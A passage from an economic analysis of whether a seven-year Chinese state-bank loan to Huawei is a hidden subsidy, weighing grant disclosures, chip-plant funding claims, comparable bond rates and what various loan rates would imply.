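More recent grants are harder to measure. Huawei reported 8.3 billion yuan of "other income" for the first half of 2026, down from 12.7 billion a year earlier. According to 周 and 吴, this includes government grants and gains from selling assets, which the half-year report doesn't separate. Grants could therefore be anything up to about 1.8% of revenue for the period, and it isn't clear whether they rose or fell. The OECD complains that many Chinese companies that used to list their grants in detail now give only a single total under "other income".

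The largest reported sum would have gone to chip plants. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was buying and building plants under other companies' names. The association estimated that Huawei was getting about $30 billion for this from the central government and the city of Shenzhen, 13 times the October loan. The association represents Huawei's competitors and hasn't shown how it arrived at the figure, so the figure is best treated as a claim. But if Huawei got even a tenth of that amount, state money for factories matters far more to it than any discount on this loan.

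### Industrial policy or ordinary lending?

The best evidence that the loan is industrial policy is how China's state banks work. Officials regularly instruct them to support industrial goals by lending at close to the base rate, according to the OECD's 2025 paper. ICBC's head office overruled compliance staff in London to keep Huawei's business, as Alecci reported. The seven-year term also suits a government that wants Huawei to keep developing chips regardless of its profits.

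The central bank's September package is weaker evidence. It encouraged lending for technology shortly before the loan, but it was aimed mostly at small companies and infrastructure in China. Huawei's offshore loan in 2019 took two months to arrange, and if this one took as long, the talks began before the package.

There is also a good case that the loan was ordinary business. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and steady cash flow, according to an academic quoted in MNI's *PBOC To Boost Tech Loans Via Structural Tools*, and young technology companies usually have neither. Huawei had negative cash flow in early 2026, but it is profitable and has a long record with its banks. The same three state banks lent to ByteDance alongside foreign banks, so they lend to large technology companies on terms that private banks also accept.

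Other companies also borrow at low rates. In November ZTE set a rate of 1.70% on a 1 billion yuan technology bond in mainland China, after professional investors bid within a range of 1.40% to 2.40%. Huawei's three-year bonds paid about 1.5% in August. State banks are large buyers in that market and also help to sell Huawei's bonds, so these rates don't reflect only private investors' views of Huawei's credit. Still, a bank that can earn only about 1.5% on a Huawei bond has a commercial reason to lend to Huawei at a higher rate, even without an order from Beijing.

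Both readings can be true, since officials may have wanted the banks to lend and the banks may have charged a normal price. The formula would then give a subsidy of zero, although Huawei would have gained the benefit of a lender that wouldn't leave because of US sanctions. If foreign banks would refuse to lend to Huawei at any price, there is no foreign commercial rate to put into the formula.

### What the interest rate would reveal

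A seven-year rate of 1.5% would be hard to explain as ordinary lending, because Huawei pays at least that much to borrow for three years, and the Chinese government pays only slightly less to borrow for under two. A rate of 3% or more would suggest that the banks charged for the extra risk. At around 2.4%, Huawei would be paying about the same as Tencent despite the US sanctions. That might mean a discount of about half a percentage point, or only that Chinese banks don't see the sanctions as much of a threat to repayment.

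If the rate floats, testing for a subsidy would also require the margin over the benchmark and the fees. The multinational banks that Huawei approached before it settled on Chinese lenders may have quoted a price. Such a quote would be the best available measure of the commercial rate, but none of the banks has disclosed one.
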